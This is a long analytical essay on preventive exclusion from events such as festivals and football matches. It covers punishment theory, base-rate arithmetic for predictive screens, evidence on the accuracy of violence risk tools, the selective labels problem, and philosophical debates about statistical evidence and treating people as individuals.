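Ashworth and Zedner argue that people facing preventive orders should have the rights of a criminal defendant from the start. Others deny that the orders are punishments. Ferzan argues that a punishment is intended to impose a loss, while a preventive measure imposes one only as a side effect. Lord Hope, a judge in a House of Lords case about anti-social behaviour orders, said that their purpose was "to impose a prohibition, not a penalty".

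Nathan accepts that the orders are punishments and gives up the claim that every punishment needs strict safeguards. On his account, a hardship imposed by the state is a punishment if the community as a whole reliably takes it as condemnation. The judge's aim doesn't settle the matter. Similarly, someone who wears a swastika in a Jewish neighbourhood to honour its Sanskrit origins, knowing how residents will take it, still insults them.

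Nathan then argues that states often condemn people by imposing hardship on them without a trial. Officials cut the benefits of people who haven't looked hard enough for work, police order people causing a nuisance to leave an area, and prisons move inmates who break the rules into harsher cells. Since many of these practices seem acceptable, he sees no general rule that a state needs proof beyond reasonable doubt whenever it condemns someone in this way.

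The examples show that some punishments need less than a full trial, but most of those punishments are much milder than an order lasting years. It would be reasonable to demand stronger proof as the hardship and condemnation grow. Liz Campbell, whom Nathan discusses, takes roughly this view of control orders against suspected terrorists, and would require at least "clear and convincing" proof. Nathan admits that his approach could legitimate oppressive policies. He proposes weighing the harm an order prevents against the damage it does to liberty and reputation, which leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever does the weighing.

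The English Court of Appeal took nearly the opposite position in *Gough v Chief Constable of Derbyshire* (2002). Carl Gough and Gary Smith, two Derby County supporters, challenged two-year football banning orders that magistrates had made under section 14B. The court treated the orders as preventive and the proceedings as civil. But because the orders restrict people so seriously, it told magistrates to apply a standard of proof that would in practice be "hard to distinguish from the criminal standard".

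That standard could apply only to what the men had already done, since nobody can prove that a fight will happen. The court expected predictions to rest mostly on past conduct that the police had proved to that standard. So although the judges denied that they were punishing Gough, they offered him more protection than the philosopher who would call the ban a punishment.

Calling the orders preventive is a little less convincing today, because an order under section 14B now lasts at least three years and a supporter can't ask the court to end it until two-thirds of that time has passed. Someone who stops being a risk after six months therefore stays banned for at least another eighteen months.

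### Excluding someone without blaming them

One of the Birmingham men told the judge that he would not contest a long injunction. When the judge announced that he would name the man publicly, the man changed his mind and fought the naming in court, but lost. The restriction was the same either way, so he was fighting the stigma. The council had also included another man in the order by mistake, and getting him removed took a year.

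In a chapter in the collection by Holmen and colleagues, Christopher Bennett asks what exclusion expresses, and his title refers to the complaint that such measures are "degrading". Bennett is best known for a theory of punishment as a symbol of condemnation. Chau (2016), in *Bennett's Expressive Justification of Punishment*, argues that the theory fails to justify punishment, but also separates three kinds of expression that are useful here. Roughly, people can express blame communicatively, by sending a message; motivationally, by acting out of a feeling; or symbolically, by doing something that stands for blame whatever they meant or felt.

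An organiser can mostly avoid sending a message of blame. It can write to the woman privately, say that it is refusing everyone in her group this year, and add that it doesn't think she did anything wrong. It is also unlikely to act from resentment, since it has 10,000 applications and has never met her. The symbolism of exclusion is harder to control, because if stewards turn her back at the gate in front of a queue, bystanders will assume that she has done something wrong, even if the stewards are polite.

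Turning people away doesn't always express blame. A full venue does it without anyone feeling accused. People judge what a refusal means partly from the reason they suppose lies behind it, and when the reason is predicted disruption, it always reflects badly on the person refused. The organiser can truthfully tell her that it doesn't blame her for anything she did, but not that it trusts her not to cause disruption.

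Other people may miss this distinction. If neighbours learn that police used a bail condition to keep a man away from Notting Hill Carnival, many will take him for a criminal, although no court has convicted him. On Nathan's test, the condition may then count as a punishment whatever the police intended, at least if most people would react the same way.

Compensating the banned person might help show that the ban isn't a punishment, since we don't compensate people for punishing them. Nathan suggests that a large payment could distinguish a preventive order from punishment, but he expects the public to dislike the idea. If he is right about that, the public probably does want these orders to condemn the people they restrict.

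Keeping the names private does less harm, because the people concerned can still learn the reasons, which they need to correct a mistake. At Tomorrowland, the police withheld the reasons.

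## How many harmless people a predictive screen shuts out

Some of the people an organiser turns away with a predictive screen would have behaved. How many depends partly on how accurate the screen is, but mostly on how rare disrupters are among the applicants.

### Ten harmless people for every disrupter

Suppose that 50 of the festival's 10,000 applicants would disrupt it if admitted. This gives a base rate of 0.5 per cent, the share of applicants who would cause disruption if admitted. The organiser's screen flags 80 per cent of the disrupters and 4 per cent of everyone else, and the organiser refuses everyone flagged.

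The screen catches 40 of the 50 disrupters. It also flags 4 per cent of the 9,950 harmless applicants, which is 398 people, so the organiser turns away about ten harmless people for every disrupter. The screen's positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who would have disrupted, is 40 out of 438, or about 9 per cent.

The screen is still fairly good, since it cuts the number of disrupters inside from 50 to 10. It classifies 96 per cent of applicants correctly, but an organiser who flagged nobody would be right about 99.5 per cent of them, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a screen when nearly everyone is harmless.

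Now suppose the organiser uses the same screen only on the 100 applicants whom stewards ejected in earlier years, 20 of whom would disrupt again.

| | All applicants | Applicants ejected in earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Number screened | 10,000 | 100 |
| Would disrupt if admitted | 50 | 20 |
| Disrupters refused | 40 | 16 |
| Harmless people refused | 398 | about 3 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 per cent | 83 per cent |

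The screen flags 80 per cent of disrupters and 4 per cent of harmless people, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a disrupter by 20. Among all applicants, a flag raises those odds from 1:199 to about 1:10. Among people with an earlier ejection, it raises them from 1:4 to 5:1. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of disrupters flagged and *f* the share of harmless people flagged, the share of flagged people who are disrupters (the positive predictive value) is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

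The right-hand column probably overstates how well the screen works. If the screen relies partly on past ejections, it will do worse in a group where everyone has been ejected before.

For the screen to be right about half the people it flags in the left-hand column, it would have to flag only 0.4 per cent of the harmless applicants, a tenth of the share it flags now. That would be hard to achieve. The psychiatrist George Szmukler makes the same point about patients, according to *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*. He argues that violence is so uncommon among people with mental disorders that even a highly accurate instrument would make many errors.

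### How sure the organiser has to be

Refusing ten harmless people to stop one disrupter might still be worthwhile if the disruption is bad enough. Let *p* be the chance that an applicant would disrupt, *C* the cost of refusing a harmless person, and *H* the harm that refusing a disrupter prevents. If the organiser refuses the applicant, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that it has imposed the cost *C* for nothing. If it admits the applicant, there is a chance of *p* that the harm *H* happens. Refusing is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

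*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a disruption is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, refusing someone does more good than harm only when their chance of disrupting is above 10 per cent. The people whom the screen flags among all applicants have an average chance of 9 per cent. If *C* is the harm of one wrongful refusal, refusing them all prevents 40 disruptions, worth 360*C*, but wrongly shuts out 398 people, a harm of 398*C*. The organiser would do slightly better to let them all in.

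*H* includes only harm that only refusal would prevent. If stewards could avert two-thirds of the harm by promptly removing people who misbehave, *H* would fall from 9*C* to 3*C* and the threshold would rise from 10 to 25 per cent. This matters most for the 100 people with an earlier ejection, because their base rate of 20 per cent is enough on its own to justify refusing them all at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

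The same calculation applies to the man who threatened to storm the stage. A steward assigned to him would avert four-fifths of the expected harm, so *H* is 1.8*C*. Leaving aside the steward's wages, the organiser would need to be about 36 per cent sure that he would disrupt the event to justify refusing him entry.

The average risk of a flagged group doesn't show whether some members are above the threshold for exclusion and others below it. Suppose that 38 of the 438 flagged applicants each have a 50 per cent chance of disrupting, and the other 400 each have a chance of about 5 per cent. If the threshold is 10 per cent, the organiser should refuse the 38 and admit the 400, even though the screen flagged all 438.

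Nobody can measure *C* and *H* precisely, and the organiser has a reason to underestimate *C*. A sold-out festival can sell a refused applicant's ticket to someone else, so the refusal costs it almost nothing, while a brawl loses it money and perhaps its licence. If it counts only its own losses, its threshold is close to zero. Having to pay £150 to each harmless person it refuses would make it take some of their loss into account.

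### Whether anyone may make this trade

The English judge William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, then *C* is 10*H*, and a court should convict only when it is more than 91 per cent sure of guilt. The festival's screen shuts out ten harmless people for every disrupter it stops, which is nearly the reverse of Blackstone's ratio. A host that adopted his threshold would have to admit even the flagged applicants who had been ejected before, because it could be only 83 per cent sure that they would cause disruption.

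Blackstone's ratio is about criminal punishment, so it is not a good guide to how sure a festival must be. But some people would object to the whole calculation, whatever numbers the organiser chose. Nozick, for instance, thought of rights as limits on what anyone may do to others, not as quantities to maximise. On this view, the benefit to the crowd can't justify wronging one harmless person.

A criminal court believes that each person it convicts is guilty. An organiser that refuses 438 people, 398 of them harmless, should believe that each would probably have behaved, unless it knows more about that person. It knowingly burdens people it thinks are probably innocent, which a court must never do. A defender of the calculation can point out that every criminal court convicts some innocent people, and that few who know this want to abolish trials, but that comparison leaves out this difference.

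But bag searches do that too, so this objection, like the one about undeserved burdens, is much weaker against refusing someone a ticket than against imprisoning them.

The screen can also be defended to each harmless applicant who risks being refused. Suppose that each disrupter injures one member of the crowd. Without the screen, an applicant who means no harm has about a 0.5 per cent chance of injury. With it, her chance falls to about 0.1 per cent if she gets in, but she has a 4 per cent chance of being wrongly refused. The added risk of refusal is about ten times the reduction in her risk of injury, so the screen is in her own interest if the injury would be more than about ten times as bad for her as losing the weekend. In that case, she could agree to the screen before knowing whom it will flag.

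This defence works only if the risk of refusal is spread fairly evenly. If most of the 398 are young people from one town, young people from that town bear most of the risk while the rest of the crowd gets the protection, so they would have little reason to agree.

The formula also works badly when the possible harm is very large. If a massacre is a million times as bad as a refusal, then under the formula the organiser should refuse anyone with more than a one-in-a-million chance of attempting one, and the organiser could hardly show that anyone's chance was lower. Searching everyone's bags is more sensible, since that also reduces the risk of a massacre.

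### Patients released by a court ruling

Predictions that someone is dangerous are rarely tested, because the authorities usually lock up the people they think are dangerous. In New York in the 1960s, a court ruling undid such decisions for a large group at once.

Johnnie K. Baxstrom was a prisoner whom New York had declared mentally ill. When his sentence ended in 1961, the state kept him in a secure hospital run by the prison system. The US Supreme Court held in *Baxstrom v Herold* (1966) that the state had denied him the equal protection of the law. New York then had to move nearly a thousand patients in the same position to ordinary mental hospitals. According to the sociologist Steadman, the state considered them among its most dangerous mental patients. He and his colleagues followed 967 of them for four years and found that only 20 per cent were assaultive.

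Researchers looked more closely at a sample of 98 patients whom the hospitals later released into the community. Fourteen of them were arrested or returned to hospital for violence against people. Being under 50 and having a serious criminal history distinguished these 14 from the others fairly well. The researchers measured criminal history with a score that covered juvenile record, number of arrests, violent convictions and the severity of the original offence.

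A rule based on those two facts would have flagged 36 of the 98 patients. Eleven of the 36 became violent and 25 did not, while only 3 of the other 62 became violent. The rule would therefore have caught 79 per cent of the violent patients, much like the festival's screen, but it would also have flagged more than two harmless people for each violent one. It would have made 28 mistakes, twice as many as predicting that nobody would be violent.

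Even this probably overstates how well the rule would work elsewhere, because the researchers chose it after seeing how the same 98 people had behaved. The patients were also middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals, so they may have been much less violent than younger patients would be. However, some violence surely never led to an arrest or a return to hospital.

Later evidence is more favourable to predictions. Zeiss, Fenn and colleagues compared patients whom California had committed for an extra 180 days as dangerous with 31 similar patients whom it had not. Over the next one to five years, 61 per cent of the first group and 26 per cent of the second had a recorded physical assault. The commitment decisions evidently had some predictive value, but the difference appeared only after the first year, and accuracy varied with the patient's ethnic group. No assault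 was recorded for 39 per cent of the patients committed as dangerous.

### How accurate modern risk tools are

Psychiatrists and courts now use structured tools that score people on a fixed set of factors. The largest relevant review, *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), combined 73 samples from 13 countries. About 24 per cent of the 24,847 people in those samples offended over an average of four years.

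The tools for predicting violence gave a moderate or high rating to 92 per cent of the people who went on to be violent, and a low rating to only 36 per cent of those who did not. The median positive predictive value was 41 per cent, so preventing one person from being violent would require detaining about two people. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support using the tools alone to decide detention, sentencing or release.

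That 41 per cent depends heavily on who was in the samples, where the median base rate of violence was 32 per cent. In a group of 100 people with that base rate, the tools would flag about 29 of the 32 who would be violent and 44 of the 68 who would not. If a tool with the same error rates screened our festival's applicants, it would flag 46 of the 50 disrupters and 6,368 harmless people, or about 138 for each disrupter flagged. Much of the problem comes from counting moderate ratings as flags. A stricter cut-off would flag far fewer harmless people, but it would also miss more disrupters.

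The review also found that 91 per cent of people rated low risk were not violent. This figure, the negative predictive value, can make a tool look better than it is. At the festival, 99.9 per cent of the people the screen clears would behave, but so would 99.5 per cent of all applicants.

Newer research hasn't changed the picture much. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools used on 10,460 people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. The usual measure of such tools is the chance that they score a random person who reoffends above a random person who doesn't, so a coin toss gets 0.5. For violent reoffending, the averages for four tools ran from 0.64 to 0.72. In the nine studies that reported more detailed measures, the positive predictive value, which is the share of people flagged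 as high risk who went on to reoffend, ranged from 30 to 74 per cent. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias.

The closest match to the festival is a tool called OxMIV, which Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2017) described in *Identification of low risk of violent crime in severe mental illness* and based on the records of 75,158 Swedish patients with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or similar conditions. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* reports that the tool flagged 62 per cent of the patients who committed a violent crime and 6 per cent of the others. Its positive predictive value was 11 per cent, or about eight wrong flags for every right one. The figures imply that only about 1 per cent of the patients committed a violent crime in the period studied, so the tool faced much the same difficulty as the festival organiser.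 Its designers presented it as a way to identify people at low risk.

A festival that bought a tool with good published results would still have to check that it works on festival-goers. Douglas, Pugh and colleagues (2017) point out in *Risk assessment tools in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry* that there is little reliable and unbiased data on the accuracy of such tools, and argue that users need this data to match each tool to its setting.

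### The criminal records of banned German supporters

For *Kriminelle Fußballfans*, Albers, Feltes and Ruch obtained federal criminal register extracts for 2,722 people, almost everyone under a nationwide football stadium ban in Germany in March 2012. Clubs usually impose these bans when the police notify them of an investigation, so most rest on suspicion. Albers and his colleagues had expected to find mainly youthful misdemeanours.

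Of the 2,722 supporters, 1,885, or about 69 per cent, had a criminal sanction on record. Some 42.5 per cent had one for causing bodily harm, about 24 per cent for insulting someone and 17 per cent for resisting officers. Very serious violence was rare. Supporters over 30 had records about as often as younger ones, although courts convict fewer people at that age and the register deletes most old entries.

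By comparison, one German estimate is that half of young men have received some sanction by the end of their 25th year, so the banned supporters clearly weren't a random sample. Bans do seem to reach people with more violence in their past. But this is weaker evidence about false positives than it might appear, because the extracts date from 2013 and some of the entries may concern the very incident that led to the ban. Albers and colleagues also warn that the police watch known supporters more closely and so catch them more often, and that the resulting records then seem to justify more watching.

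A record of violence also doesn't mean a high chance of violence at the next match. Suppose a supporter fights at one match in 300. His chance of fighting is 0.3 per cent at any one match and about 10 per cent over a season of 30. But a season's ban also makes a harmless supporter miss 30 matches instead of one. A fight would have to be nearly 300 times as bad as a missed match to justify either ban. A host therefore can't make up for a weak prediction by banning people for longer.

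### Two very large screens

France's national vetting service made 1,204,650 checks for the 2024 Paris Olympics, according to a report for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. It checked athletes, workers, volunteers, journalists and others, but not ordinary spectators. It issued 6,772 adverse opinions, about 0.56 per cent of the checks, and the organisers had to follow those that concerned the Olympic sites.

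The 2024 checks produced 198,290 matches in the files that the service searched, about thirty for every adverse opinion, though one person could produce several matches. In their report, the deputies take this as evidence that officials did not automatically refuse people for being in a file, which would have been illegal. That seems right, but officials can still misjudge people when they consider each case. Some of the people refused had never been convicted of anything. One of them, Hugo, told the news site Mediapart that he thought he was refused for joining two or three demonstrations with the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

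French officials adjusted their threshold roughly as the formula recommends. For people who lived or worked near the opening ceremony, or were visiting the area, a refusal could mean losing access to their home or job. The vetting service therefore ignored their criminal records and objected only to people with links to terrorism, violent radicalisation or a violent movement. It objected to 296 people out of more than 400,000, and the Paris police authority upheld only 146 of those objections. According to the report, the police followed more than 95 per cent of the service's opinions overall, but nearly all of those opinions were favourable, so the figure doesn't show how often the police rejected an objection.

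Nobody knows how many of the 6,772 would have done harm. If ten of them were each planning a serious attack, the other 6,762 refusals were mistakes, at least as protection against attacks. Accepting that many mistakes to stop ten attacks means treating an attack as at least 676 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Many people would accept that if an attack could kill someone, but it is harder to accept if the ten were planning to unfurl a banner.

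Airbnb, the home-rental company, screens bookings to prevent house parties. Its *Cracking down on summer holiday parties with anti-party technology* (2025) lists some of the factors the screen uses: the type of home, the length of the stay, the distance from where the guest lives and whether the booking is last-minute. *Our anti-party system returns for July 4 weekend* (2026) reports that the screen stopped more than 20,000 people in the United States from booking an entire home over the July 4 weekend in 2025. In 2025, fewer than about 0.06 per cent of American stays led to a report of a party.

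Those figures allow a rough estimate of the false positives. Even if the people stopped were fifty times as likely to hold a party as guests whose bookings went through, only 3 per cent of them, or 600 out of 20,000, would have held one. The other 19,400 would have been harmless. The true number of false positives could be lower, because parties are probably more common on holiday weekends and neighbours don't report them all.

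Yet this may be a reasonable screen, because Airbnb still offers the people it stops a private room or a hotel. If being stopped costs a harmless guest £50 and a party does £2,000 of damage, the threshold for stopping a booking is a party risk of about 2.4 per cent. A family booking a house for a reunion would put the cost well above £50, which would raise the threshold. Fortune (2022) reported Airbnb's finding that the technology cut reports of unauthorised gatherings in Australia by 33 per cent, which suggests that it stops some parties, though the company has an interest in the result.

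### Mistakes about who someone is

All these false positives are errors of prediction. The host has the right facts about the right person, who would have behaved well if admitted. A host can also make an error of identity and refuse someone because of another person's record. It can usually catch that error before the event by checking a date of birth or a photograph, but it can't check how someone it excluded would have behaved.

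Base rates also matter when an organiser checks names against a ban list. Suppose five people on a festival's list apply under their own names, and a name search also wrongly matches one in every thousand other applicants. With about ten thousand other applicants, the search produces about ten wrong matches and five right ones, so two-thirds of the people the organiser would refuse are not on the list. Checking dates of birth would clear nearly all of them with little effort, while better predictions of how banned people behave would clear none. The wrongly matched applicants are no more dangerous than the other applicants.

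Sometimes the record belongs to the right person but is misleading. Ruch and Feltes, in *Gewalttäterdateien*, find that German police files of "violent offenders" include many people who have committed no offence and have only been subject to a police measure. Albers and colleagues explain that an identity check or an order to leave an area can be enough for an entry in the file on sport, if the police have grounds to expect the person to commit serious offences. A club that treats the entry as proof of violence mistakes an earlier prediction for a fact about what someone did. The police case for keeping Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters out of Villa Park in 2025 also contained factual errors throughout.

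Someone refused because of another person's record needs a quick way to prove who she is, while someone with a misleading entry needs to see it and challenge it. The man whom Birmingham's council mistakenly included in its injunction needed a year to get out of it. Neither remedy helps the 398 people whom the festival's screen flagged using correct information about them, but who would have behaved.

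### Why refused applicants leave no evidence

After the weekend, the organiser can count how many of the people it admitted caused trouble, but not how many of the 438 it refused would have. It therefore can't tell whether the screen was wrong about 398 of them or all 438.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A "label" is the outcome that a tool is meant to predict, and earlier decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A defendant whom a judge releases may turn up for trial or commit another crime, but one who stays in jail has no chance to do either. Tools that advise courts on bail therefore have to learn from people whom judges had already decided to release.

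The problem gets worse if the organiser uses each year's results to update the screen. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a simple case in which a model accepts only one type of person, and everyone it accepts turns out as predicted. Retraining the model on them pushes it to the most extreme setting available, because the data never include a counterexample from the people it rejected. A festival's screen could get stuck in the same way. If it starts by refusing everyone from one town, later data will include nobody from there, and the screen can't correct itself.

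If a screen refused 438 people and incidents fell from 50 to 10, the organiser would have some reason to think it works, because refusing 438 people at random would stop only about two of the 50 disrupters. But better weather or more stewards could also reduce incidents, and even a large fall wouldn't show which of the people refused were harmless.

Accidents can supply the missing evidence, as the ruling in *Baxstrom* did. Yoder (2020) describes a study by Jesus Padilla, a psychologist at California's Atascadero State Hospital, of ex-offenders whom the state had classed as sexually violent predators but released on technical grounds. The magazine *Reason* reports that recent studies of people like these, including some whom states never committed, found reoffending rates of about 3 to 11 per cent. Many sexual offences go undetected, so the true rates are probably higher. In the same way,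 if two festivals with similar crowds use different thresholds, the one that admits more people can see how those refused by the other behave. The French authorities could have followed up the people whom the Paris police let into the ceremony area against the vetting service's advice.

The organiser can also create the evidence by trial admission, which means letting in some of the people it would otherwise refuse and counting how many disrupt. Suppose it admits 100 of the 438, chosen at random. If the screen is as good as the organiser believes, about nine of them will disrupt, give or take five or six. If the screen is no better than chance, there will probably be one disrupter or none, so one weekend is enough to tell the two cases apart.

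If a disruption is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the trial prevents more harm than it causes. Nine disruptions do 81*C* of harm, where *C* is the harm of one wrongful refusal, but admitting the 91 harmless people prevents 91*C*. Good stewards nearby would reduce the harm from disruptions. The stewards who record incidents should not know which people are in the trial, or they may watch those people more closely and find more trouble.

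Trial admission is wrong for people suspected of planning something grave, because nobody should experiment to find out whether a man will bring a knife. It is most useful for people near the threshold, where the organiser is least sure and a wrong guess either way does the least harm. It slightly raises the risk to the rest of the crowd, and the organiser should say so when selling tickets.

Employers face a similar choice, since they see how well people perform only if they interview or hire them. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies a screening algorithm that deliberately explores instead of picking only the applicants who look best on past data. The researchers say the ideal test would assign screening methods at random, but they had only a firm's past records, so they faced the selective labels problem too. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the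 decisions*, discusses new statistical methods for evaluating a decision system with data from the old one. Such methods make better use of old records, but a festival that has refused everyone from a certain town for ten years has no recent records of how people from there behave.

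## Whether facts about similar people can justify excluding one person

If the organiser refuses the nineteen-year-old because most people in last year's incident log were her age and from her town, it is using facts about other people to decide about her. A fuller log would make the prediction more accurate but might not make the refusal fair. The best-known argument that accuracy isn't enough concerns people who sneaked into a rodeo.

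### The gatecrasher paradox

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say whether one spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The chance that A didn't pay is therefore 50.1 per cent. In a civil case, a plaintiff normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, so A should apparently have to pay the admission money. By the same reasoning, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators one by one and win every case, though everyone agrees that 499 of them paid.

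Cohen thought that "our intuitions of justice revolt" at this, and concluded that courts do not use the mathematicians' kind of probability.

A higher percentage doesn't solve the problem. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a stadium where only ten of the thousand people present bought tickets. Each person there is 99 per cent likely to be a gatecrasher, yet it still seems wrong to convict one of them on that figure alone, even though convicting them on a video that was no more reliable would seem fine.

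Only about 9 per cent of the people the festival's screen flags would cause disruption, so the organiser has much weaker evidence against each of them than the rodeo has against A. The organiser also needs less evidence, because it is refusing a ticket rather than proving a debt. The paradox still matters to the organiser, because it suggests that some evidence is flawed in a way that a higher probability wouldn't fix.

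*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) objects that courts don't work like Cohen's rodeo. Courts start from a particular act and ask whether the defendant did it, whereas the rodeo's organisers start from a person and ask whether he did something wrong. This is a fair criticism of the rodeo as a model of a trial, but the rodeo is quite a good model of a host predicting disruption, because the host always starts from a person and the act it fears has no date or victim yet.

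### Thomson on evidence with a causal link

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) describes a woman who swerves to avoid a weaving taxi late at night and breaks both legs. She couldn't see the taxi's colour, but six in ten of the cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. Most people are uncomfortable with making Red Cab pay on that evidence, although it is 60 per cent likely to be responsible.

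Thomson suspects that people want evidence causally connected to the fact in dispute. If a witness thought the cab looked red, the cab's color would explain that impression. If Red Cab had thrown its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain why one of its cabs caused the accident. If a drunk driver crashed a red cab four blocks further on, his drunkenness would explain both crashes.

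Such evidence can be less reliable than statistics, since witnesses make mistakes about colour. Thomson explains its value with a lottery. Bert holds five of the hundred tickets, so Alfred can be 95 per cent sure that Bert will lose, but he doesn't know it. If Alfred says he knows, and Bert throws his tickets away, Bert can complain whether or not he would have won. Nothing guarantees that Bert will lose, whereas in another lottery the seller guarantees Bertha's loss by tearing up her stub before the draw. A jury that relies on Red Cab's share of the taxis is in Alfred's position, and if its verdict is true, that is just luck. Thomson has considerable sympathy for the view that such a verdict is unjust.

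No one can have witnessed a disruption that hasn't happened, but Thomson's other two kinds of evidence can support predictions. The plan to storm the stage would help cause the storming, as the party would have helped cause the crash. If heavy drinking led a man to throw bottles last summer and he still drinks heavily, the drinking may lead him to throw them again.

A guarantee about what someone will do is harder to find. Tearing up the stub settled the outcome of Bertha's lottery, but people can abandon a plan, as the three ticket-holders in Denver did. An organiser who needed a guarantee could exclude almost nobody. Thomson allows some leeway, because how sure people must be before they say they know something depends on how much a mistake would harm the listener. She would promise a guest, without checking, that there was cold chicken in the icebox, but not if a mistake would be terrible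 for the guest.

The organiser can also say only that the risk is too high, without claiming to know what an applicant would do. That may be true even if she would have behaved well. Thomson's worry therefore applies most strongly to an organiser that tells an applicant, or other people, that she is a troublemaker.

### Evidence that would have been different

Enoch and his co-authors reject the causal theory of knowledge behind Thomson's argument. Their own test is whether a belief is "sensitive", meaning that the person would probably not have held it if it were false. Suppose you believe, based only on million-to-one odds, that your lottery ticket lost. If it had won, you would still believe it lost. But if you believe it lost because you read the winning numbers in a newspaper, you would probably have read different numbers if it had won. On this test, only the newspaper gives you knowledge,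 even if the chance of error is the same in both cases.

The rodeo case fails this test. If A had paid, about 501 other people would still have climbed the fence, and the organisers would still have sued him.

Enoch and colleagues then argue that courts shouldn't care about knowledge for its own sake. Suppose parents could choose the legal system their children will live under. In one system, courts convict only when they know that someone is guilty. In the other, they sometimes convict without knowing but convict fewer innocent people. Choosing the first would make a fetish of knowledge, they say. In their view, courts should distrust statistics because convicting people on that basis weakens the incentive to obey the law, an idea they take from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. If 98 per cent of a crowd are gatecrashers and courts convict on that basis, John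 will be convicted even if he buys a ticket, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one. The festival has the same problem if it refuses people however they behave.

Taken literally, the sensitivity requirement rules out most predictions. Last summer's ejection would be in the log even if the bottle-thrower were going to behave this year. The online threat comes closer to meeting it, since someone with no plan usually doesn't announce one, but a post from June would still be there if the man changed his mind in July. Phoning him the week before the festival would help, because his answer might change with his plans.

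The legal scholar Michael Pardo thinks that courts should care instead about safety. A belief is safe if it couldn't easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against his. Safety wouldn't help the organiser much either, because people can easily change their minds.

The argument from incentives applies much better to predictions of future conduct. It supports excluding the bottle-thrower because of his record, but not the nineteen-year-old because of her age. Enoch and his co-authors add that using people's records gives those with bad records less incentive to behave well.

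They also suggest that using statistics may not be suspect when someone is only taking precautions against harm. An organiser would call any refusal of entry a precaution. The precaution argument is convincing for a barrier in front of the stage, but less so for keeping one named person out for the weekend.

### Schauer's defence of generalising

Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), denies that evidence about an individual differs in kind from evidence about groups. People believe an eyewitness because eyewitnesses are usually right, and they take a threat seriously because people who make threats are more likely to do harm than people who don't. Liu and Liang (2020) give another example. Hearing someone call another person "sweetie" seems to be evidence about those two people, but it suggests they are a couple only because mostly couples talk like that. They quote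 Schauer's conclusion that an apparently individualised analysis "is simply an aggregate of stereotypes".

Schauer judges a generalisation by whether it is sound, meaning that the trait makes the conduct more likely, even if there are many exceptions. He accepts that justice sometimes requires giving up a sound generalisation. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), he uses insurers as a model, since most people accept that they set drivers' premiums by generalising.

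Schauer is right that the organiser can learn nothing from either the threat or the postcode without a generalisation. Thomson had already answered that this is compatible with her view. Even if every causal claim rests on statistics, people can still ask for evidence of a cause, and the statistics then affect how sure they can be that they have found one. The insurance comparison is also weaker support for a ban than it seems, because an insurer charges a young driver more but still covers him. The festival's equivalent is to ask for a bigger deposit.

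### Treating people as individuals

People who object to profiles often say that everyone should be treated as an individual. *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, by Munch and Knudsen, quotes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's 2011 definition of this idea. A host treats someone as an individual if and only if its treatment is informed by all the relevant information reasonably available to it, "statistical or non-statistical". On this definition, a host that ignored the incident log would fail to treat the nineteen-year-old as an individual.

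The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson objects that this turns a complaint about disrespect into a general duty to be careful with evidence. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), he gives the example of a town that tests every dog for aggression instead of banning certain breeds. The town treats each dog individually, but it owes the dogs no respect for who they are. People are individuals in a further sense, because they partly shape their own characters through their choices.

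Eidelson draws two requirements from this. A host must give reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how a person has used that freedom. It must also predict her choices in a way that still treats them as hers to make. He doesn't object to the use of statistics in itself. His example of a failure is an employer that rejects someone for a criminal record despite obvious evidence of reform.

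The second requirement is vaguer than the first. An organiser can sincerely say that the nineteen-year-old might well behave herself and still refuse to let her in.

Munch and Knudsen make a different criticism. Wrongly locking someone up disregards their autonomy but not obviously their individuality, so disregarding one can't be the same as disregarding the other. They think people are entitled to have others notice their agency, including what they do with others as a group.

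### Four grounds for refusing a ticket

Most of these theories concern courts or discrimination, so applying them to a festival stretches them a little. The last two columns show only whether the organiser would be treating the person as an individual, and fairness requires more than that.

| Ground for refusal | Thomson | Enoch and colleagues | Schauer | Lippert-Rasmussen | Eidelson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
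| He posted a plan to storm the stage | Yes, the plan would cause the disruption | Yes, he could have kept quiet | If such posts predict disruption well enough | Yes, after checking whether he meant it | Yes, if a change of mind would count |
| Stewards ejected him last year | If the cause probably persists | Yes, he could have behaved | If ejections predict well enough | Yes, after looking at the year since | Yes, unless there is evidence of reform |
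| Her friends fought elsewhere | If they would draw her in | Doubtful, since behaving well wouldn't help her | If it predicts well enough | Only alongside her own record | Only alongside her own record |
| Her age and postcode | No | No | If they predict well enough and justice allows it | Only if nothing better is reasonably available | Only if nothing about her choices is reasonably available |

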